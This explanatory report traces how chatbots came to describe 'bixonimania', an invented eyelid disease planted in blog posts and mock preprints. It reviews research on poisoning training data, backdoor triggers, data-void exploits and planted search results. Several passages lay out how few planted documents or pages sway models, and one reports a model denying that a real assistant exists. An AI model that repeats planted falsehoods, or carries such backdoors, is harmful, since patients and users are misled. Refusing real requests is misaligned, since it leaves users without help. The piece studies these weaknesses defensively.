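Perplexity's answer is the best evidence that the planted texts reached the chatbots, because a model would hardly arrive at one in 90,000 by chance. Gemini's mention of blue light is also fairly specific, unless it came from the question. Copilot's answer is the weakest evidence, since a model could have guessed all of it from the name and the fact that most unfamiliar diseases are rare.

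The team could have settled this by asking about a second invented disease that it hadn't planted anywhere. Copilot might have called that one intriguing and relatively rare too.

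## Did the disease come in through training or through live search?

Live search is the more likely source of the chatbots' April 2024 answers, though some may have been based only on the user's question. Training almost certainly does not explain them, because the first Common Crawl archive that could have contained the word "bixonimania" came out on 1 May, after all of those answers. By 2026 the disease could have entered chatbots' answers through either training or search, and nobody appears to have published a test that distinguishes the two.

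### From a web page into a model

The training route starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies. *April 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez, 2024) reports that Common Crawl's April 2024 crawl collected 2.7 billion pages in two weeks, 0.98 billion of them from addresses it had not visited before. Common Crawl publishes the raw pages and a plain-text version less than a tenth the size.

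A developer then filters the text with programs that remove duplicates, spam and garbled pages, often by fairly crude rules. These rules depend more on how a page is written than on whether it is true, so a fluent blog post about an invented disease would have a good chance of passing. The developer mixes the remaining text with text from other sources, trains the model on it, adjusts the model's behaviour with further training, and tests the model before release.

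All this takes time. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with information up to September 2021, as Jones notes in *Major media organizations are putting up “do not enter” signs for ChatGPT* (2023). The gap later shrank, but the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in April 2024 still had a cut-off of December 2023.

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Medium did this to OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Medium blocks OpenAI’s GPTBot, paves way for coalition against content scraping AI*. OpenAI was therefore less likely to collect the bixonimania posts directly. It could still have received them through Common Crawl, unless Medium had blocked that crawler too. The mock papers were on another site with its own rules. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking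 may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised content.

### From a question to a web page and back

Live search also needs a crawler, but a search company runs its crawler all the time and adds new pages to an index, a database it can search quickly. According to Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, Bing gives priority to relevant pages it knows about but has not yet indexed, and to pages that seem to have changed.

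Copilot sends search queries to Bing, and the user may not see them. Windows Central reports in *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model* that Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, called using Bing's results "grounding" and said it reduced inaccuracies. Grounding can reduce inaccuracies only if the pages Bing finds are accurate.

A site can block training crawlers and still allow the ones used for live search. Of the 50 biggest news sites analysed by the journalism trade publication Press Gazette, 32 allowed Perplexity's live-search crawler and only nine allowed Common Crawl's. A chatbot may therefore be able to quote a page that its developer could not have collected for training.

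### Osmanovic Thunström's explanation

Osmanovic Thunström explains the result mainly through Common Crawl. She told Scientific American that she planted the word on blogs because they are open sources that crawlers pick up, and that anything that goes into the archive "will come out as information". This is largely right as a general account of where models get their knowledge. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* calls Common Crawl one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI since OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020.

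But she also said that she "noticed immediately" that the chatbots had picked up the blogs, which is too fast for training. She believes the later journal citation made the disease rank "even higher". That remark fits live search more naturally, because search engines rank pages, but it could also describe training, since a developer may give journals extra weight in the training data.

### What the dates rule out

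| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February–5 March | Common Crawl collects pages for its February/March archive |
| 16 March | Date of the Medium post "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" |
| 30 March | Date on which the detector paper's authors say they consulted another Medium post |
| 12–25 April | Common Crawl collects pages for its April archive |
| 13 April | Copilot describes the disease |
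| 15 April | The team submits the detector paper |
| 26 April | The detector paper goes online |
| 27 April | Perplexity gives the figure of one in 90,000 |
| 1 May | Common Crawl releases the April archive |
| 6 May | The trial paper goes online |
| 18–31 May | Common Crawl collects pages for its May archive |
| 3 June | Common Crawl announces the May archive |

The February/March crawl ended eleven days before the first known post, according to the crawl dates in Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez's *February/March 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2024). The April crawl could have included the posts, but it had been running for only a day when Copilot answered, and it ended the day before the detector paper went online. The earliest archive that could contain either paper is from the May crawl, described in Common Crawl's *May 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2024).

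A company with its own crawler could have collected the posts sooner. But training could explain Copilot's answer only if the company had collected the posts, trained a model on them and released it within 28 days of the first post. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, the newest of which had a training cut-off three months before the word "bixonimania" existed.

That leaves live search, the question itself and guesswork. They are not equally likely for all four chatbots.

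In a 2024 support document, Microsoft called Copilot in Bing "an AI-enhanced web search experience" and said it based its answers on search results when users wanted information, as someone asking "What is bixonimania?" would. At least two Medium posts were probably online when Copilot answered, if the date of 30 March in *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* is genuine, but the paper is full of invented details. Nobody has shown that Bing had indexed either post. Live search is the best explanation, but Copilot's answer was vague enough to have been a guess.

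Perplexity normally fetches web pages before it answers, and its answer included a figure from the hoax. This is the clearest case of live search among the four.

Google had launched the main models behind Gemini by February 2024, before the posts appeared. Gemini could use Google's search engine, and it named blue light as the cause. It must have found this on the web unless the user had mentioned blue light first, as some of the test questions did.

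In April 2024, only paying users could have ChatGPT search the web. The free version ran on GPT-3.5, which had an even older cut-off, and OpenAI did not begin offering search to free users until May. A model would not produce the exact word "bixonimania" by chance, so a free user who saw it in an answer that April must have typed it first. According to da Costa, ChatGPT brought up the disease with people who had asked only about their eyelids. If that is right, those people were using the paid version with search, or the conversations took place later.

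The same reasoning applies to the conversation that Osmanovic Thunström acted out for Scientific American, in which an unnamed chatbot suggested bixonimania after ruling out conjunctivitis and allergies. The chatbot must have taken the word from one of the planted texts or from something written about them. If the conversation took place in spring 2024, the chatbot found the word by searching.

### One in 90,000 as a tracer

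A chatbot that gives the prevalence as one in 90,000 has almost certainly received text from the hoax, unless the user supplied the number. A model making up a prevalence would more likely produce a round figure like one in 100,000.

The figure is less useful for telling which text the chatbot received. The detector paper is the obvious source, given the timing of Perplexity's answer, but the first known blog post, "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", could well have given the same figure. The post is now offline, and retellings of the hoax don't include the number it gave, if any.

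If the figure was only in the paper, Perplexity's software found and used a new preprint within about a day. If the figure was also in the post, the software had up to six weeks to find it. Both periods are too short for training, so the figure is evidence for live search either way.

The team could have learned more by giving a different prevalence in each text, for instance one in 70,000 in the first post, one in 80,000 in the second and one in 90,000 in the paper. They could then have traced any prevalence a chatbot stated to one of the texts. The team could also have put one text on a site that allowed search crawlers but blocked training crawlers. If a chatbot had given that text's number, even years later, it would probably have found it through live search.

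### Why the search results contained no contradiction

Search engines rank pages by comparing them with one another. Microsoft (2023), in a document about its AI-powered Bing, listed relevance, quality and credibility, and freshness among the features that weigh heavily in the ranking. This works well for "conjunctivitis", because a hospital's page can rank far above a careless blog post. In early April 2024 the only pages about bixonimania, as far as anyone knows, were the team's own. They were new and matched the query exactly, and although their credibility was poor, there were no more credible pages to rank above them.

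Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic on which a search finds little or nothing from reliable sources. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea for search engines, and it also applies to chatbots that rely on them. An invented word is an extreme case. Doctors write pages to correct false beliefs about real diseases, but they had no reason to write that bixonimania does not exist until somebody claimed that it did.

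*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in political news by testing a claim about the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers, and suggested that the network was "grooming" the models by flooding the web with falsehoods for them to learn or retrieve.

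On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Three prompts were about false claims that major news outlets had already debunked. The other ten were much narrower. Five came from NewsGuard's report, and five closely followed particular Pravda stories, down to names and places too obscure for anyone to have debunked.

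Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, nearly all from Copilot. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of these answers, and the researchers' own narrow prompts produced 20. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited the network because they found little else on those subjects, and that there was little sign of successful grooming.

The numbers support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They are evidence that the network has not changed the models' answers in general, but they do not show that planting failed. Someone who plants pages for a search engine to find would also expect them to surface mainly on narrow questions, where they have few competitors. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, puts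 more weight on deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids.

Bixonimania needed both a search term with no existing results and a planted text for searches to find. Osmanovic Thunström provided both by coining the word and then publishing text about it. This took far less effort than the Pravda network's flood of articles, because she had no competition for the top search result.

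It also helps to explain why the disease surfaced so late when she described only symptoms. Plenty of clinics and health services have pages about red or swollen eyelids, so "pink eyelids" is not a data void. As she ruled out the common explanations and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses, any search query the software built from the conversation would have become narrower. Few medical pages connect blue light with pink eyelids, so the planted texts would have been much more likely to appear. But the same conversation could also have led a model that had learned the word in training to produce it, so the late appearance does not show whether the disease came from training or live search.

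### Why the answers depend on wording and date

A chatbot that can search the web does not always do so. In a more recent note on Copilot, Microsoft says it uses search results "for certain conversations" in which users want information. The same product can therefore answer one question using the web and the next using only what it learned in training.

Suppose a chatbot searches with probability *s*. Let *a* be the chance that it calls bixonimania real after a search, and *b* the chance that it does so without one. Overall, the chance of a wrong answer is

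*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

The wording of a question affects all three numbers. A chatbot may be more likely to search when asked directly about an unfamiliar word than when chatting about tired eyes. A question that assumes the disease exists, such as how to treat it, may raise both *a* and *b*.

The date mainly affects *a*. In April 2024 a search could find only the planted texts, so *a* was probably high. Since the news coverage of April 2026, a search finds articles about the hoax, so *a* should be much lower. But *b* stays the same until the company changes the model. A model that learned the disease from the mock papers could therefore still describe it as real with search off, but call it a hoax with search on.

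This could explain why ChatGPT gave two opposite answers in March 2026. If *a* were 0.2, because a search could turn up the warnings in the papers, *b* were 0.8, and ChatGPT searched half the time, it would have called the disease real in half its answers. These values are only an illustration, and the search could also have led to the wrong answer and the model's weights to the right one.

The Pravda study gives some reason to doubt that chance alone caused ChatGPT's reversal within days. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated identical prompts, ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok changed their verdict on a false claim in only 3–4% of comparisons, and Gemini in 17%. If ChatGPT was as consistent about bixonimania, the reversal more likely came from a change in the prompt's wording, the search results or the model. But it may well have been less consistent, because it had far less information to draw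 on. In an earlier study of Perplexity and the chatbots that became Gemini and Copilot, Makhortykh and colleagues found disagreement in up to 53% of answers for one of the chatbots.

### What would settle the matter

The most direct test is to switch search off. Developers can often call a particular dated version of a model without web access, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run an open-weight model, one whose weights the company has published, offline. A researcher would ask about bixonimania using one version with a training cut-off before March 2024 and another with a cut-off between June 2024 and March 2026. A later cut-off would be no use because the training data could include news reports about the hoax.

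If both versions described an eyelid disease caused by blue light, the question must have hinted at the answer. If only the newer one did, it had very probably learned about the disease in training. If neither did, but the newer one described it once the researcher let it search, the description came from live search.

The tracer would make this test more precise. With an open-weight model, a researcher can read off the probability *p* that the model assigns to "90,000" as the continuation of "Bixonimania affects roughly one person in". The comparison would be

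*R* = *p*(newer model) / *p*(older model)

If the older version gave 0.002 and the newer one 0.3, *R* would be 150, which would be hard to explain unless the newer model had trained on the figure. The researcher should check the same sentence with the names of other rare diseases, in case the newer model is more likely to produce the number 90,000 for any of them.

This would reveal what a model knows today, but not where Copilot got its answer in April 2024. Common Crawl's records could show whether the disease could have come in through training later. Each crawl has a free index where, as Archivarix explains, anyone can enter a page's address to see whether and when the crawler captured it. The April 2024 archive also includes the robots.txt files it collected, which may show whether Medium had asked it not to crawl the site. A capture would not prove that any company had kept the page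 after filtering.

Complete screenshots would be the best evidence of where the first answers came from. Copilot and Perplexity both list links to the pages they use, so a screenshot from 13 April with a link to the gptmanuscript account would show that Copilot had retrieved the hoax. It would be slightly weaker proof that Copilot's description came from that page, because chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers, as Alyukov and colleagues point out.

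## How much planted text does it take to change a chatbot's answers?

One page can change the answers of a chatbot that searches the web, if nobody else has written about the subject. Training is much harder to influence. Researchers have needed about 250 documents to teach a model a meaningless reaction to a trigger phrase, and usually thousands to make it accept a false statement. Osmanovic Thunström planted only four texts, which is another reason to think that the first chatbots to describe bixonimania found it by searching.

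### Medical misinformation in training data

In a study published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a collection of text that developers often use to train language models. They replaced a small part of it with AI-written medical misinformation. When the misinformation made up as little as 0.001% of the training data, the risk of medical harm from the resulting models rose significantly.

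The falsehoods came from three fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery, according to the technology site TechSpot. One was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

A significant increase can still be small, so the models may not have repeated the falsehoods most of the time. But conditions were also less favourable to the falsehoods than in the bixonimania case. Doctors have written a great deal about anaesthesia, and the Pile includes some of it, whereas text from before the hoax contained nothing accurate about bixonimania.

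### How 250 documents planted a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, argue that the percentage of planted text in the training data is the wrong measure. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models normally train on more text, so the team trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. It also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

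The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. They wanted a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty −log *p* per token. A perplexity of 50 roughly means that the next token is as hard to predict as a pick from 50 equally likely ones. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

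The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on models of every size with 250, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It worked even on the largest models, which had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The pattern also held for other behaviour. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. This took about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000.

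Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish trigger still works after the safety training that companies give a model before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. Their largest model is also small by commercial standards.

More importantly for bixonimania, a model that produces gibberish after an odd string of characters has learned only that one tends to follow the other, not anything false about the world. To count as having accepted a false fact, a model has to repeat it in answer to differently worded questions, and ideally draw conclusions from it.

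### Turning a percentage into documents

The number of documents in a percentage depends on how much text the model trains on. If planted text makes up a share *s* of *T* training tokens, and each document has *d* tokens, the number of documents is

*N* = *sT* / *d*

The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and their 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. 0.001% of that training data is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents. 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the data. The table repeats the calculation for their smallest model, at 20 tokens per parameter, and for a hypothetical model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

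| Training text | Documents in 0.001% | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 71 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | about 1,550 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens | about 89,000 | 0.0000028% |

Large models are fairly safe if the effect depends on the planted text's share of the training data, because few people could get 89,000 documents into it, but they are as exposed as small models if it depends on the number of planted documents. Souly and colleagues have good evidence that the number is what matters for triggers. This may not hold for medical falsehoods, since a bigger collection of text also contains more true statements about vaccines or anaesthesia, though it would not contain any more true statements about bixonimania.

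If each of the four bixonimania texts were 1,680 tokens long, they would total about 6,700 tokens, or 0.0000026% of 260 billion. The blog posts were probably shorter than that. By either measure, the texts fall far short of the amounts that worked in these experiments, although copies on other websites would have added to the total.

### Teaching a model a false fact

*Believe It or Not* (2025) gives a higher figure for false facts. The researchers further trained models on documents written to support a false claim, and typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents before the models' answers matched the claim. Less plausible claims required more.

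These documents averaged only about 500 tokens, so they totaled one to five million tokens. There were 8 to 40 times as many documents as in the trigger experiment, but only about 2 to 12 times as much text.

A greater variety of documents helped instill the least plausible claims. When the researchers kept the amount of training constant but used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, belief in one such claim fell from 80% to 50%.

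*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) includes a test with far fewer documents. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 40 false facts. The belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so most of the increase came within the first 100 documents.

The 8% doesn't show that a single paper could change a chatbot's answers. The model may have accepted some of the false facts without any training on these documents. The documents were also not scattered among billions of tokens of other text, as a web page would be in a normal training run. This difference in training also makes the figure of 2,000 to 10,000 hard to compare directly with the 250.

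An invented word falls somewhere between a trigger and a false fact. Like a trigger, "bixonimania" hardly ever appears in other text, so a model has no competing associations with it. Completing "Bixonimania is" with "a rare disorder of the eyelids" is also a fairly simple pattern to learn. Teaching it to a model might take far fewer than 2,000 documents, though none of these experiments tested a made-up disease in this way.

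### Repeating a falsehood and acting on it

A model that gives a false answer when asked directly may not use it elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country. When the researchers directly compared the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

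The researchers then used the models' knowledge in a game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about groups of four cities. It picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than with models trained on true statements.

The reverse can also happen. After 500 statements per country, some models still preferred the true capital when asked directly, but the program picked the false one more often than before.

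This means a model could describe bixonimania fluently when asked about it by name but hardly ever suggest it to a person with pink eyelids. A test that uses only the name would exaggerate the danger to patients, though a correct answer would not rule that danger out.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real misinformation, Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, models asserted in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions did not mention arson.

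The models often retained the story of the arrests after they had lost the number. This is a problem for using the prevalence of one in 90,000 as a tracer, because a model could lose that figure and still describe an eyelid disease caused by blue light.

All these experiments start with the false text already in the training data. Getting it there is also difficult, because developers discard much of what crawlers collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and filtering, and concludes that poisoning is feasible through public discussion areas on other people's websites. Earlier research had mostly considered well-known sources such as Wikipedia.

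### One page on the live web

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat planted text without being trained on it, and in 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed that a single article can be enough. He posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and put himself first, citing a made-up contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims as fact within 24 hours.

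He also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping. The interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, looked them up during the recording, and the AI summary at the top of Google's results described two of them, with names and cities.

Germain chose silly subjects to avoid misleading anyone about something important, but he found companies using the same weakness to sell things. Some AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online. Others presented promotional material as financial advice. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

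Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named him as champion. He thinks this was mainly because more pages contained his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to explain that it was false. When he first made the claim, his page had been the only one on the subject.

These are demonstrations, and Germain does not report how often the chatbots ignored his page. He and Pierre-Louis also asked about subjects that hardly anyone else would have written about, so their questions were much more like "What is bixonimania?" than like a question about sore eyes.

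### A controlled test of planted pages

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a controlled version of the bixonimania test. The researchers prepared 56 false stories in business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one web page about each. Some stories used an invented term, some gave an old term a new meaning, and others attached a false claim to a recent event.

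After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro three questions about each story, in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. In nearly all of these, the chatbot used the page's content and linked to it.

The website made the biggest difference:

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 78% | 38% | 52% |
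| New website, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Osmanovic Thunström did not have to build up a site of her own, because Medium and Preprints.org are established sites that publish other people's work. Guerra and colleagues treat an established site as the expensive option for an attacker, but her texts were probably closer to the first row than to the other two.

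The timing is also consistent with this. Google indexed the pages in the first two rows within 48 hours, and AI companies' crawlers had found the ones on the established site by the tenth day. Copilot described bixonimania 28 days after the first known post.

Before putting any pages online, the team asked ChatGPT about 23 of the stories, a check that the accounts of the bixonimania test don't mention. It denied 17 of them. For the other six, it related the question to something real, three times with unsupported claims. So ChatGPT, at least in 2026, did not simply agree with every invented term. Copilot may have been more likely to do so in 2024.

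One of the invented health terms was "Microbiome Boost Therapy", supposedly a rapid treatment for the gut. Five of the nine answers about it cited the planted page. The researchers dropped another health term because it promoted a made-up medical regimen that could have harmed someone who found it, so they did not test the most dangerous kind of claim.

The choice of chatbot and the tone of the question had no clear effect on whether the planted page appeared. With only 56 stories, Guerra and colleagues could rule out large effects but not small ones. They planted one page per story and regard their results as a lower bound on the effect of planting several.

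### Planted pages among real ones

Most health questions already have plenty of good pages to answer them, which makes it harder for planted text to change a chatbot's answer. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case without putting anything on the web. The researchers took real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, replaced up to three of the top results with planted pages that promoted a particular product or service, and gave the altered results to 13 models. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the promoted product or service.

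The success rate, averaged over the different kinds of planted page, was 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and 31.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The planted pages were always among the results, so these rates don't account for the difficulty of getting a page there.

The choice of model mattered a great deal here, unlike in the test by Guerra and colleagues. This may be because some models can check a planted page against the real pages around it, which no model can do in a data void. But this is only a guess, because the two teams mostly tested different models.

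The number of separate sources mattered too. One planted page misled Gemini 3 Flash 39% of the time, but two pages that appeared to come from independent sources misled it 55% of the time, and three misled it 77% of the time. Adding copies of the same source or changing the position of the pages in the results made almost no difference.

Across the 13 models, a set of three pages that cited one another worked best on average, with a success rate of 37%. The bixonimania texts were a little similar. They appeared under different names on a blog and a preprint server, and the detector paper cited a Medium post as the work of a research foundation. A model that counted sources could have mistaken one team's texts for several people's work.

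### Which defences helped, and what they cost

Alber, Oermann and colleagues checked a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the established relationships between them. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, according to NYU Langone. The check works with any model and runs quickly on consumer hardware.

The check would still miss about one harmful statement in twelve, and the 91.9% does not measure how often it rejects true ones. If 1% of 10,000 statements were harmful and the check wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would catch 92 harmful statements and flag 990 harmless ones. The 10% is hypothetical, but even a modest rate of false alarms would make the warnings easy to ignore.

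This method should easily catch an invented disease, because the disease isn't in the database. But it would have to flag missing terms, which would include real diseases that doctors had only just described.

The most popular public medical exams for AI models did not reveal the poisoned models in the NYU study. Tian and Rizoiu found something similar with a general test of 14,042 questions. A model trained on false capitals scored 0.31 points lower than one trained on the true capitals, a difference that could easily be chance. A broad exam has few questions, if any, about the specific facts that someone corrupted.

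After the models in the capital-city game were retrained on correct information, they again gave the right capital when asked, but their choices that depended on it did not fully recover.

Human readers also did poorly. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two doctoral candidates in medicine searched 200 texts for poisoned ones. Their average F1 score was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were poisoned and 0.09 when only two were. An F1 score combines the share of poisoned texts that a reader finds with the share of flagged texts that are actually poisoned, and a perfect score is 1. A reader who flagged 21 texts and caught one of the two poisoned ones would score about 0.09.

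Two readers are a very small sample. The poisoned texts were also subtle alterations of ordinary medical writing, without clues as obvious as the mention of Starfleet Academy in the mock papers' acknowledgments. People should do better with the mock papers if they read that far.

Chen and colleagues tested an instruction that told models to examine their sources, compare them and look out for manipulation. It lowered the attack's success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. The instruction is easy to add and worth using, but Gemini still gave the attacker's recommendation about a quarter of the time.

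A model can also wrongly reject something real. In a separate test, the same team asked for help installing add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. With no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were genuine. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten well. After the researchers planted pages about add-ons that did not exist, Claude refused all ten requests and GPT-5.4 mini recommended the fake add-on every time. In medicine, a chatbot that rejects too much could tell a patient that a real rare disease is a hoax.

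Users could do little to protect themselves in the tests by Guerra and colleagues. Sceptical questions made a warning more likely, but warnings still appeared in only 54% of the ChatGPT answers that drew on a planted page and 29% of the Gemini answers that did. Across all question tones, 73% of the answers that drew on a planted page had no warning. Asking the chatbot to check its own answers may not help much either. When Chen and colleagues had models grade their own answers about consumer technology, the models rated the corrupted answers about twice as credible as a separate AI grader did.

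*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a medical review, recommends several layers of protection, including checks against medical databases. It describes hidden instructions in retrieved text as often more pressing than poisoned training data for tools already in use. The bixonimania texts had no hidden instructions, so a filter that looked only for commands would have let them through. Plain false evidence can work better than a command. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, hidden commands succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 2.3% of the time, while false evidence hidden in the same places succeeded 18.2% of the time.

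They suggest that search tools should check whether sources that agree are really independent. This might have linked the two bixonimania papers, which had the same lead author. In a data void there may be no independent source, but a chatbot could at least tell the user that its whole answer comes from a blog and an unreviewed paper. The same warning would appear for a real disease that a single clinic had just described, and it would be fair there too.

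## How did the disease get into a medical journal?

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, the study of dark circles that Cureus published on 27 November 2024, brought bixonimania into the medical literature in one sentence that cited the trial paper. Nobody has established how the study's three authors came across the trial paper. An AI tool may have suggested it, but an ordinary web search is an equally good explanation.

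### What the article reported

Saumya Banchhor, Sanjeev Gupta and Aneet Mahendra worked in the dermatology department of a medical college in Mullana, in northern India. From January 2023 to July 2024 they examined 250 patients with periorbital melanosis. They inspected the skin under magnification and ultraviolet light and asked about sleep, stress, sun exposure and other habits. The darkening was mild in 144 patients, moderate in 95 and severe in 11.

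Patients with worse darkening spent more time at screens, averaging 3.1 hours for mild cases, 5.3 for moderate ones and 6.6 for severe ones. Differences this large would seldom arise by chance (*p* = 0.004). The paper concludes that long screen time contributes to the condition, perhaps by straining the muscles around the eyes. The data don't establish this, because the study had no control group and did not follow patients over time. Something else, such as age or occupation, could account for both the screen time and the darkening.

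The paper then mentions the invented disease: "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". POM stands for periorbital melanosis. The paper adds that research on the mechanism was under way.

The sentence gives a second reason why screens might darken the skin, but none of the results depend on it. The paper sorts its patients into four types of periorbital melanosis, and bixonimania is not one of them. It records no pink eyelids. Four patients had bluish-grey pigmentation, and the rest had shades of brown or brownish black.

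The trial paper is the fourth of 13 entries in the reference list. The entry lists three invented authors, the full title, including "r-BS design", and the paper's address on Preprints.org. That address now leads to the withdrawal notice.

### Why Cureus retracted it

The journal retracted the article by Banchhor and colleagues on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. According to the three-sentence retraction notice, the editorial staff no longer had confidence in "the accuracy or provenance of the work" because the editor-in-chief had objected to three irrelevant references. The notice contains no objection to the patients or the measurements, and no allegation that the researchers used AI. They disagreed with the retraction, but the notice does not give their reasons.

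The notice describes only one of the three references, the one to the fictitious disease. Another may be the sixth entry, a 2021 article on the concept of stress. The authors cited it for the Jellinek sign, a darkening of the eyelids in people with an overactive thyroid, but a history of stress research is an odd source for that.

Cureus could have removed the sentence in a correction and left the results alone. "Provenance" suggests why it did not. If authors cite a paper that they cannot have read properly, an editor has reason to wonder how they produced the rest of the text.

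The numbers give some cause for concern too. One table lists 96 patients with at least eight hours of screen time. Another gives the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) for each grade of severity. In a group with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the share of patients at eight hours or more can be at most

*s*² / (*s*² + (8 − *m*)²)

For the mild cases, *m* is 3.09 and *s* is 2.07, which allows at most 21 of the 144 patients. Because screen time cannot be negative, the averages alone allow at most 63 of the moderate cases and 9 of the severe ones. The total is therefore at most 93, three fewer than the article reports. Unless the two tables measure screen time differently, at least one figure is wrong. An innocent slip could easily explain the discrepancy, which the notice does not mention.

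Tangermann writes that Nature asked the journal about "several papers" that alluded to bixonimania, and Smithsonian magazine refers in general terms to scientists who cited Osmanovic Thunström's papers. Neither identifies a second article. Osmanovic Thunström guesses that other authors cited her papers and that reviewers stopped them, but acknowledges that she cannot know.

### Did an AI tool supply the reference?

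Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that Banchhor and colleagues had not read the paper they cited. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the growing number of fake references in academic papers indicates that researchers rely on AI "without actually reading" their sources. These remarks suggest that Banchhor and colleagues asked a chatbot about screens and dark circles and copied the reference it gave them.

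It could have happened that way. Perplexity was already repeating the hoax's figures in April 2024, and the authors were still collecting data in July. The irrelevant references would also fit, since chatbots often cite sources that do not support their claims.

But people did that long before chatbots, and the reference is surprisingly accurate. Language models often invent references when they write them from memory. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had invented 35 of 176 references on mental health. It gave DOIs for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

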